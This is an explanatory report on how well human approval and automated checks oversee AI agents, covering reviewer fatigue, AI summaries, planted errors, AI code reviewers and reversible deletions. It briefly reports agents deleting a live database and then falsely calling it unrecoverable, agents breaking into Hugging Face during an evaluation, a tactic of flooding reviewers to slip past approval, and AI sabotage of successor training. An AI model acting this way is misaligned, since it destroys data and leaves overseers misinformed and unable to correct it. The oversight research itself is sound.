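A list of omissions raises *s* in the formula because it makes errors visible without requiring the reader to go through the whole original. But AI models also produce the list, and they may overlook the same fact as the model that wrote the summary. Farzi and colleagues haven't tested whether lawyers catch more errors with the prototype. A deposition also contains hundreds of facts that a good summary should leave out, and a reader who has to dismiss most of them may soon stop reading the list.

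### The case for AI summaries

Human-written summaries leave things out too. Emergency doctors often begin their notes with one sentence about the patient's history and current complaint. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked 21 emergency physicians to compare pairs of these sentences for 99 visits. The treating doctor had written one sentence in each pair and an AI model had written the other, but the physicians didn't know which was which.

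On a five-point scale, raters scored the AI's sentences higher than the doctors' for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred the AI's sentence in 50.5% of cases and the doctor's in 38.4%. The doctors' sentences had more nuance but sometimes omitted key details.

The method may have favoured the AI. The physicians checked both sentences against notes from an earlier hospital stay, the same notes the AI had used to write its sentence. The treating doctor had also met the patient, so a true detail from that conversation might have looked like a mistake. In addition, no one made a decision from the summaries. A reader who has only the sentence can't judge whether it is complete, as a physician with the notes can.

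AI summaries have also worked well for readers without expertise. *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. People who read the AI versions correctly identified the direction of the decision about 80% of the time, an 11% improvement on people who read summaries from the legal website Justia, but they still got it wrong about one time in five. Most of these readers would probably never have read the full opinion, so their realistic alternative to a good summary was no information.

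These studies are a good argument for letting AI write summaries that people would otherwise write themselves, but a weaker one for using AI summaries in an approval step, where the system that writes the summary is often the one whose action needs approval. A doctor's sentence about a patient also depends on one person's selection of facts, but the doctor isn't usually asking the reader to authorise something irreversible based on it.

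A summary is sometimes more useful than the original. A manager who gets 40,000 rows and no explanation may give up, which supports IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short. If the real problem is that the company has no backup, she could learn that from one sentence in a summary but not from the rows. She can use a good summary to understand what she is deciding and where the danger might be, as long as she then checks the records herself.

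### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies randomly assigned people facing the same irreversible decision to see either a summary or the original. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let everyone open the agent's full record, Nielsen and colleagues kept the complaint on the screen, and Worledge and colleagues gave both groups the case file. The product test compared summaries with originals, but it had no wrong answers, and participants did not bear the consequences of their choices. *JudgmentLens* (2026) compared an AI-structured view of court judgments with the ordinary PDF for 16 readers without legal training, but it measured reading speed, comprehension and workload, and did not ask readers to approve anything.

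The argument that summaries weaken approval rests partly on logic and partly on evidence from related tasks. The logic is sound for someone who sees only the summary. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because it depends on how often summaries hide serious errors, how often people open the original, and how well they check it.

A company could measure this by adding a comparison to the kind of test that Green recommends, using a copy of its database and a few planted errors. One group of managers would see only the agent's summary, another only the records, and a third the summary with a link to the records. The company would count the errors each group stopped and the good requests each group refused, and measure how long each group took. It would also record how often the third group followed the link when nothing in the summary looked wrong.

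The company would need more managers to detect a smaller effect. Suppose each manager sees one planted error among many good requests. If the true detection rates were 27.5% and 59%, as in the invented example, the company would need about 35 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates were 30% and 40%, it would need about 350 in each group.

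## Which arrangements make human review more than a formality?

Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to improve human review but have tested few of them on people who check AI systems. In one trial, doctors did better when a coloured signal warned them about doubtful AI advice. In another, making their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer didn't help doctors. Most other remedies, such as rotating reviewers or requiring a senior colleague's signature, rest on argument or on experience in other fields.

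### Sending fewer requests

If attention runs down with use, every unnecessary request makes it less likely that the next important one gets a proper look. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, her capacity *C*, and then gets worse. At request number *n*, her chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

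A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action among the first 25, half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

In one arrangement, software scores the risk of each action, sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer, and runs the rest without review. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run unreviewed, while a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that she tires. Turan simulated both effects on 125 possible actions by coding agents.

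| Capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, reviewing about two-thirds of actions works better than reviewing all of them. But two-thirds isn't a sensible target for a real company, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. Most agents propose far fewer dangerous actions, so a good filter could send reviewers a much smaller share. Turan also acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people.

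Choosing which requests to drop is hard too. Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers, and the labels agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe.

Unlike real reviewers, the model's reviewer is perfect when fresh. In Anthropic's test, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending fewer requests would have fixed only a small part of the problem.

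Someone who has gained influence over an agent could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a policy that sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, a harmful action hidden among 50 harmless ones has a 40% chance of approval. If the policy sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of requests, so that a flood restricts what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. This is untested, but it seems better than leaving a tired reviewer to carry on.

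A little evidence comes from outside Turan's model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that sending people only selected cases improved detection of real problems by about 15% at a 1% false alarm rate.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as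 many changes to handle.

The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The total number of changes also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. AI systems took over much of the reviewing, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

In the remaining human review, the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer has a fairly fixed amount of close attention, although someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

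It isn't clear that the software got worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents and cover only a short period. The measures are also least useful for irreversible actions, which nobody can undo after discovering they were wrong.

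This was only one company, and it was unusually enthusiastic about AI, but comments have become rarer elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Among code changes with no detectable use of AI, the share with a human review stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 the rate of comments had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. For changes that used AI, it had fallen to 36%. A company that only checks whether each change was reviewed would not notice this decline.

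In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-authored changes became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no support for the idea that using AI for review solves this volume problem, though that may be because overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt it.

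He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code humans review and how closely, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. For irreversible actions, this means the agent should act no faster than its reviewers can examine what it proposes.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the most relevant recent test, it didn't help to have reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice, which keeps reviewers from anchoring on the AI's view, and earlier research had suggested that such techniques can reduce over-reliance on AI.

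Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI system's answer before they listened. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. All had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it got nine of the first ten recordings right, then six, then five, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed images from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

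The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In that last block, where guessing would have given 50%, those who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for this difference, so judging first may not have done any harm, but nothing suggests that it helped.

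The physicians who judged first often abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's answer. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants reported that the AI had become less reliable without being asked directly about changes. When asked directly, 37.5% did.

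What happens to the reviewer's first answer may therefore matter more than whether the reviewer gives one. An approval step could record that answer and, if it conflicts with the agent's, block the action until another person has looked at it. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a step, but in their last block, where every AI answer was wrong, each correct first answer would have caused a stop. In the first block, most stops would have come from the physicians' own mistakes. That many false alarms might be acceptable before a permanent deletion but not for routine work.

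The experiment also differs from ordinary review. The AI failed quickly and in the same order for everyone, and the physicians had no patient to examine. By contrast, a reviewer whose agent is wrong once in 100 requests sees too few errors to learn to distrust it.

### A warning about the particular case

Qazi and colleagues had more success with a different approach. In their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal beside each recommendation.

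The signal came from other AI models. According to the trial's registration, three models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi's first trial, which involved different doctors, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points. The new trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured signal together, so it can't show which helped.

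The coloured signal gave doctors new information about which answers might be wrong. Judging first does not provide that information. Nor does a general instruction to be careful, which may be why telling Skitka's students to verify every directive made no significant difference. The accuracy figure in Qazi's trial was meant to remind doctors that ChatGPT makes mistakes, while the 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment may have made physicians doubt themselves.

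But the signal is only as reliable as the models that produce it. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and these may be easier for other models to spot than the mistakes AI models tend to make on their own. One of the three models, GPT-5.1, also powered the version of ChatGPT that gave the advice. If all the models miss an error, the reviewer sees a green light beside a wrong answer and may become more confident in it. Three models given only names and addresses could all report with high confidence that the father and son in the customer database are one person. A useful warning would need other information, such as dates of birth.

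### Planted errors

A company can't tell whether any of these measures work unless it knows how many errors its reviewers miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to mean that agents produce more than people can scrutinise, and warns that this can begin unnoticed, long before anything fails. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer misses them, the company can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

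Planted errors are well proven as a measuring tool, since Anthropic's test and both medical trials depend on them. Using them to improve reviewers is still a proposal, and none of these studies tested whether people catch more real errors when they know some are planted. They might, because planting errors makes errors less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

The software must block planted actions from running even when a reviewer approves them. The company also needs enough planted errors to judge a reviewer fairly. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five, so a single miss is a poor reason to retrain her. Even with 50 planted errors, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The result also only covers errors like the planted ones, so a reviewer who stops every request to wipe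 the whole database may still approve the deletion of the father and son.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to get good at recognising planted errors instead of real ones. Among other new measures, Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The system could record whether the operations manager opened the customer records before approving the request. This is easy to log and more informative than how long the request was on her screen.

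### Rotating reviewers and separating roles

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. They also want reviewers to do some work without AI to keep up their skills. They argue that these measures have an advantage over better screens because a scheduled break works even if the reviewer no longer notices that she is tired. Their position paper draws on research into automation and attention but reports no experiment of its own.

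Rotating reviewers should help when fatigue is the problem, but not when the screen doesn't show the error, since a rested reviewer can't see it either. Rotation can also assign the review to someone who knows less about the work.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to keep reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval, and also to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target. Its main measure of success was the number of completed changes, which fell when an engineer held up a colleague's work to examine it. The data can't show whether the target made reviews less thorough or whether the volume of changes would have done so anyway.

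Separating a reviewer from any interest in approval is probably worthwhile, but it isn't enough, because it removes only one of her reasons for approving a bad action. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment gained nothing by agreeing with the AI, and many still gave up correct answers.

### Approving one exact action

An approval can also fail after a careful review, if the agent then does something slightly different. Someone who approves "clean up the duplicates" has left the agent to decide which records those are. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for programmers, describes how to tie an approval to one exact action:

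1. The agent prepares the action without carrying it out, listing the targets, the values and the conditions that must hold.
2. Software computes a digest of that list, a short code that changes if anything in the list changes.
3. A person reviews the list and approves that digest. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes.
4. Just before the action runs, the software checks that the list and the conditions are still the same. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.
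5. Afterwards, the software records what happened and compares it with the actual state of the system.

The last step matters because an agent's own report can be wrong. According to the lecture, an agent that deleted a live database in 2025 then reported that the data could not be restored, but the restore worked. Anyone who trusted that report might have given up on recoverable records.

The lecture says an agent should not proceed just because the approver can't be reached, and it suggests requiring two approvers or a special emergency procedure for destructive actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar system, in which software carries out only the specified act and records the name of the person who gave each approval. Careless approvals would then be traceable, but the paper acknowledges that the quality of the person's judgement lies outside the system.

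No trial is needed to show that this kind of control stops an agent from swapping one action for another, as long as the agent can't bypass the software. But it doesn't prevent wrong decisions. If the manager approves the exact list of 40,000 records, the software will delete all of them, including the 300 that belong to separate customers.

A rule that cancels the approval after any change can also produce new interruptions. If 40 of the 40,000 records change in an average hour, about ten will change in 15 minutes, so the rule would cancel nearly every approval. The manager would then face repeated requests for almost the same deletion, which is how approval fatigue starts. One solution is to let the approval cover any smaller part of the list, so the software can leave out the changed records and delete the rest.

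### The power to refuse

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for effective review by clinicians: they must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. These conditions are close to the definition of a decision owner. The commentary argues for them but does not test them.

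Formal authority to refuse may mean little if a reviewer has to justify every refusal in writing or gets blamed for missed deadlines, because she then has a reason to approve. Beck and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors when they also had to supply the correct figure. A company can make refusing easier by letting the reviewer refuse with one click, making the agent's team responsible for correcting the request, and leaving the delay out of her performance figures. No study reviewed here measured how much difference these changes make.

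Senior sign-off is one way to find reviewers with both authority and knowledge. The best-known example is Amazon's reported rule for AI-assisted code changes, but The Straits Times gives no results for it. A senior engineer can probably refuse more easily than a junior one, and may notice problems a junior one would miss. The evidence on experience is mixed, though. Experience gave the radiologists in Dratsch's study some protection against wrong suggestions but made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, where only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians.

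The rule also concentrates review work on fewer people. He and colleagues' analysis by seniority included 163 engineers in the lowest tier and 181 in the senior tiers. If everyone currently writes and reviews the same number of changes, allowing only senior engineers to approve changes by the other 163 would increase the senior engineers' review load by about 40%, on top of the doubling that AI had already caused. Unless the company gives them time for this, they may review changes less carefully.

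### The deletion request again

At the operations manager's company, the agent would not have to ask her before tidying up anything it can restore. It would ask her before any permanent deletion, and these requests would be few enough that she can spend hours on one if necessary. She has no stake in the clean-up. She can refuse without giving a reason, and if she is away, the request waits.

She opens the records before she reads the agent's summary. Software that the agent doesn't control draws 400 random pairs from the whole set and shows her each pair with dates of birth and order histories. She marks each pair as one customer or two. At 30 seconds a pair, this takes a little over three hours, which is reasonable when a mistake could cost $500,000. Links from the summary to the records, discussed in "What happens when reviewers read an AI summary instead of the original?", can help her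 afterwards, but they shouldn't determine which records she sees.

The agent claims that every pair is a duplicate, so the whole deletion stops if the reviewer marks even one pair as different. Someone else must then check that pair. She can't clear it herself after reading the agent's explanation, because the physicians in the heart-sound experiment too often dropped a correct answer. If she recognises 80% of the wrongly matched pairs she sees, she has about a 91% chance of finding at least one in the sample. If she recognises only half, the chance is about 78%.

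If she finds nothing wrong, she signs the exact list of record numbers and the contents of each record, rather than a general instruction to "delete duplicates". Her signature authorizes one deletion within 15 minutes. The software does not delete any record that has changed since she drew the sample.

The log contains her name, the pairs she opened, the marks she made before seeing the summary, and the digest of the list she signed. After the deletion, the software counts the remaining records in the database itself and compares the missing ones with her list. From time to time, the company adds a few pairs to her sample that it knows to be different customers. The software removes these pairs before it decides whether to stop the deletion. After a year, the company can replace the assumed 80% with the share of these wrong pairs that she recognised.

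Even at 91%, about one faulty deletion in 11 would get through. A waiting period when the company can still restore the records would protect against some of those. The section "When should an automated check or a fixed limit take the human's place?" covers such delays and software that could compare all 40,000 dates of birth in seconds.

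## When should an automated check or a fixed limit take the human's place?

An automated check can sensibly replace a person who approves a stream of commands while doing other work, because it stops far more of the dangerous ones. The case is weaker for a permanent deletion, because whether it is right may depend on facts the check never receives. Companies can also handle such actions more simply by forbidding them, setting limits on them in advance, or making them possible to undo.

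### The case against the human click

If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands and an available automated check stops 89%, a company that relies on human approval will have more accidents than one that uses the check. In Anthropic's test, the check also blocked the same share of commands late in a session as early on, while the testers got worse.

The automated check also rarely blocks legitimate actions. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that its agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Given these figures, a defender of the strict rule has to explain why a company should accept more harm and slower work in order to have a named person approve each action.

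Keeping both the check and the person may not solve the problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, a small difference by the usual conventions.

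The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, combining them with AI improved on both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, an AI system correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, compared with 55% for people and 69% for people with the AI's help. In the same design with photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

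Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that allow the comparison, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

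### Overruling a check and adding a veto

These averages don't show that a second veto does harm. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and so could replace a right answer with a wrong one. If an action needs approval from both the check and the person, the person can't allow anything the check has blocked. The person can only block more actions, which takes time and leads to some wrong refusals. The research is therefore a better argument against letting people overrule a check than against also requiring their approval.

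But a second veto would have added almost nothing in Anthropic's test, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect even less from people as AI systems improve. It reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people who could question an AI model beat both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, much of that success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy works while people know things that the model doesn't, but once they rarely do, they accept almost everything it says.

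In one study's first experiment, an older model alone answered 75% of difficult questions correctly, while people who could consult it answered 69% correctly. In the main experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 2024 data, reports more encouraging results when people find out whether their decisions were right and get explanations from the AI. Such feedback is hard to arrange for irreversible actions, because the operations manager may learn of a bad deletion only once the records are gone.

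### Rare errors that cost a great deal

An average detection rate gives all errors equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues say it may be right to keep people in a process where the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, of which 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $5 million. An automated check that stops 95% of the small errors but misses the large one leaves losses of about $5.05 million. A person who stops only 20% of the small errors but catches the large one leaves losses of about $800,000.

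The reply works only if people catch the large errors, and there is little evidence that they do. Anthropic's testers refused very few of the commands that the check had missed. A specialist with an hour and the original records may do much better, which is presumably why Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But no one has tested such a specialist against the same check.

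An automated check also can't be held responsible for the result, but a named person can be held responsible for choosing the check, knowing how often it misses, and deciding which actions it may approve on its own. This is real ownership if the person has the test results and can switch the check off, though it doesn't satisfy people who have a claim to a human decision in their own case.

### A second AI that judges each action

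Anthropic's check has two layers, one that screens what the agent reads for hidden malicious instructions and one that evaluates what the agent is about to do. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the second layer by default blocks actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to live systems. It is meant to prevent incidents like those in Anthropic's log, in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a production database.

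Every such check trades missed dangers against false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's check, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of those in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, according to gu-log. The full version cut false alarms to 0.4% but missed 17%. Anthropic has since improved the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested it with artificial attacks. The improved check missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were meant to be hard, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

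A check can also make a person's work easier. Suppose one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, and the check has the 89% detection rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate, although these come from different tests. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about nine dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviews only the blocked actions would see about 49, of which nearly one in five is dangerous. People miss fewer errors when errors are common, so she may do better than a person who reviews all 10,000. But if she can overrule the block and approves actions by reflex, she loses most of the check's benefit.

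For the 40,000 customer records, the check might block the request because it is a mass deletion, or allow it because somebody asked for a clean-up. Either decision would ignore whether the father and son are one person. The Decoder reports that the check deliberately receives nothing that the agent's tools return, so that text in a file or web page can't manipulate it. This protects the check's independence but also withholds the dates of birth that could distinguish the father from the son.

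### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI systems already review a good deal of what other AI systems write. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written code changes with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them (84%), the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Humans may have reviewed some of these changes too.

An AI author and an AI reviewer built on related models may fail in the same places. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb raise this possibility but can't test it, because public records rarely show which model a product uses or which changes contain defects. Three of the four products they compared wrote about 60% more comments on their own code than on other products' code. These products don't appear to review their own code more leniently, but a few heavily discussed changes account for most of the difference, and comment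 counts don't measure how many defects a reviewer found.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) knew which changes were faulty when they tested AI reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* In November 2026, they had three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort.

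The reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong changes at the best setting and 78% at the worst. They rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. If 167 of every 1,000 incoming changes were wrong, Opus at high effort would let about 76 of them through.

The stricter standard may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failed test may check something nobody had asked for, according to an AI model. Of the other 23, Opus at high effort accepted 8, or 35%. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewers had described the defect. They may have been right to think it didn't matter. If they were wrong, a company could send changes with such comments to a person instead of accepting them.

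The results also show roughly how often two models miss the same errors. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku, the smallest model, missed 28 at high effort. If their misses were unrelated, they would have had about 13 in common. They had 21 in common, a correlation of about 0.57. Using both would have stopped 34 wrong changes, compared with 29 for Opus alone. Some changes may simply be hard for any reviewer, and the disputed labels would also make the models appear to err together. Still, a company can't assume that a second model from the same family provides an independent check.

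Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer in this way, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad. They didn't test human reviewers on the same changes, and people might have done no better. The experiment does show that the 89% from Anthropic's test doesn't apply to a different task. Recognising a clearly dangerous command is easier than recognising a plausible change that is wrong, and the deletion request is the second kind.

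### A ban that nobody can waive in the moment

A hard ban needs no judgement when a request arrives. In Anthropic's product, the check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own bans, which apply even if a user asks for the action. A user who still wants the action has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself, which at least makes her the one who acts.

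A ban costs the company the benefit of every good action it blocks. With *q* as the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is right, forbidding everything is better than allowing everything when

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a deletion is worth $10,000 if right and costs $500,000 if wrong. Allowing such deletions pays off on average only if less than about 2% of requests are bad. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of bad requests raises that threshold only to 2.3%, while a check that stops 89% raises it to about 15%, if it blocks no good requests. A strong check may therefore be a reason to permit an action that the company would otherwise forbid, but a weak reviewer hardly is.

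Bans work best when software can reliably recognise the forbidden action. The command alone may not be enough to identify it. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic had to give its check information about the destination. A ban can do damage in an emergency.

### Limits that a person sets in advance

A fixed limit allows an action only under set conditions. For example, the operations manager's company could let its software delete a record only if it has the same date of birth as the record it supposedly duplicates. Ordinary software can check all 40,000 pairs in seconds, without relying on an AI model's judgment.

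Suppose 5% of the records lack a date of birth, and typing errors make the dates differ in 0.5% of the remaining genuine duplicates. The rule would keep all 300 separate customers, as long as their dates are correct. It would also keep about 2,200 genuine duplicates, but this is a minor mistake because the company can delete them later. The manager's random sample of 400 pairs has at most a 95% chance of including even one of the 300, so the fixed limit is better than the human at preventing this error.

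The automated check is better only because somebody thought to include dates of birth. Suppose the company once imported customers from a firm that entered 1 January 1900 whenever it didn't know the date. A father and son who both had that date would then match, and the software would delete one of their records without warning. A person looking at a random sample might notice the odd date. She is more useful here testing the rule, before it goes into use and whenever the data change, than approving each deletion.

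How well a limit works also depends on who writes it. The rules that ordinary users wrote in Yan's experiment protected them poorly. In automatic mode, Anthropic now ignores its users' broadest permissions but still applies narrower ones. A company would do better to have someone who knows the data write the limits, and to prevent the agent from changing them.

### Making the action reversible

The remaining option is to change the action so that a mistake does less lasting damage. A company can hide records before it erases them, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or release a software change to a few customers first. If a change corrupts one account in 1,000, releasing it to 10,000 accounts instead of a million damages about ten accounts instead of 1,000. This only limits the damage if somebody notices the corrupted accounts before the release continues.

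This works only while the company controls the effect, which is harder when its agents deal with other companies' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation can no longer apply its controls once its agents operate in environments it doesn't govern.

### Thirty days to undo the deletion

Suppose the operations manager's company has no rule about dates of birth, but hides the 40,000 records for 30 days before erasing them. The agent can't shorten that period. If anyone finds a mistake, the company restores the whole batch.

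The 300 separate customers now provide information that doesn't depend on the agent. If each contacts the company about once a year, about 25 will do so within the 30 days. Staff may not realise what has happened, because when the son calls they will find his father's record under the same name and address. If they recognise the problem in one call out of 10, they have about a 92% chance of discovering it in time, but if they recognise it in only one out of 50, the chance falls to 39%.

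The table keeps the earlier assumptions that 1% of requests are faulty, that a faulty request causes a $500,000 loss, and that a review of 400 pairs stops 91% of faulty requests. The review costs about $167 of the manager's time at $50 an hour, and wrongly refusing 2% of good requests costs another $198. To be worthwhile, review in advance has to save more than $365 per request. The table leaves out the cost of restoring records and any trouble customers have in the meantime.

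| Arrangement | Average loss per request without review | What advance review saves |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent at once | $5,000 | $4,550 |
| 30 days, staff recognise one call in 50 | $3,050 | $2,780 |
| 30 days, staff recognise one call in ten | $425 | $386 |

If the deletion is immediately permanent, review is worth about 12 times what it costs. With a 30-day recovery period and reasonably alert staff, review is barely worth its cost. It is still clearly worthwhile if staff are inattentive, so a recovery period doesn't help much unless someone is looking for mistakes.

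The company can do better by moving the manager's review to the end of the 30 days. The agent could hide the records on the first day without asking her, and she would decide only whether to erase them. By the time of her review, the company would have had most of the benefit of a tidy database, so a wrong refusal would cost little more than storing the hidden copies for longer. The review would then cost about $167 and save $386. She would also know whether any customers had called about missing records.

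That final erasure is irreversible, so the strict rule still applies to it. If the software erases the records automatically on day 30, the manager's silence counts as approval, even if she is on holiday. The safer default is to keep the records until she decides. The exception is data that customers have asked the company to delete, because keeping it longer denies them what they asked for and leaves more for a thief to steal.

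## Who owns release and training decisions at AI developers?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives make the final decision to release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time). Safety staff advise them and board members oversee them, but neither company's policy requires an outsider to agree. These decisions affect far more people than the deletion of one company's customer records, and few of the people affected have any say in them.

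### What a developer can take back

The developer of a hosted model controls the computers that run it, and can withdraw the model by switching off access. That makes the release about R2 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, since customers who built products on the model would have to move to another one. But any harm that people have done with the model may be R4. If someone used it to steal a hospital's patient records, withdrawing the model won't make those records secret again.

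Publishing a model's weights is R4 from the start. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Theft has the same effect, so a decision to train a model also depends on how well the company can guard the weights.

A model can do lasting harm before anyone releases it, even though training looks easier to undo than release because a company can stop a run and go back to an earlier saved copy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. An approval step for public releases would not have covered that incident.

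Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes how AI systems used inside a developer could manipulate how it trains their successors, or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. According to the policy, sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. A recovery period would not help against sabotage that nobody has noticed.

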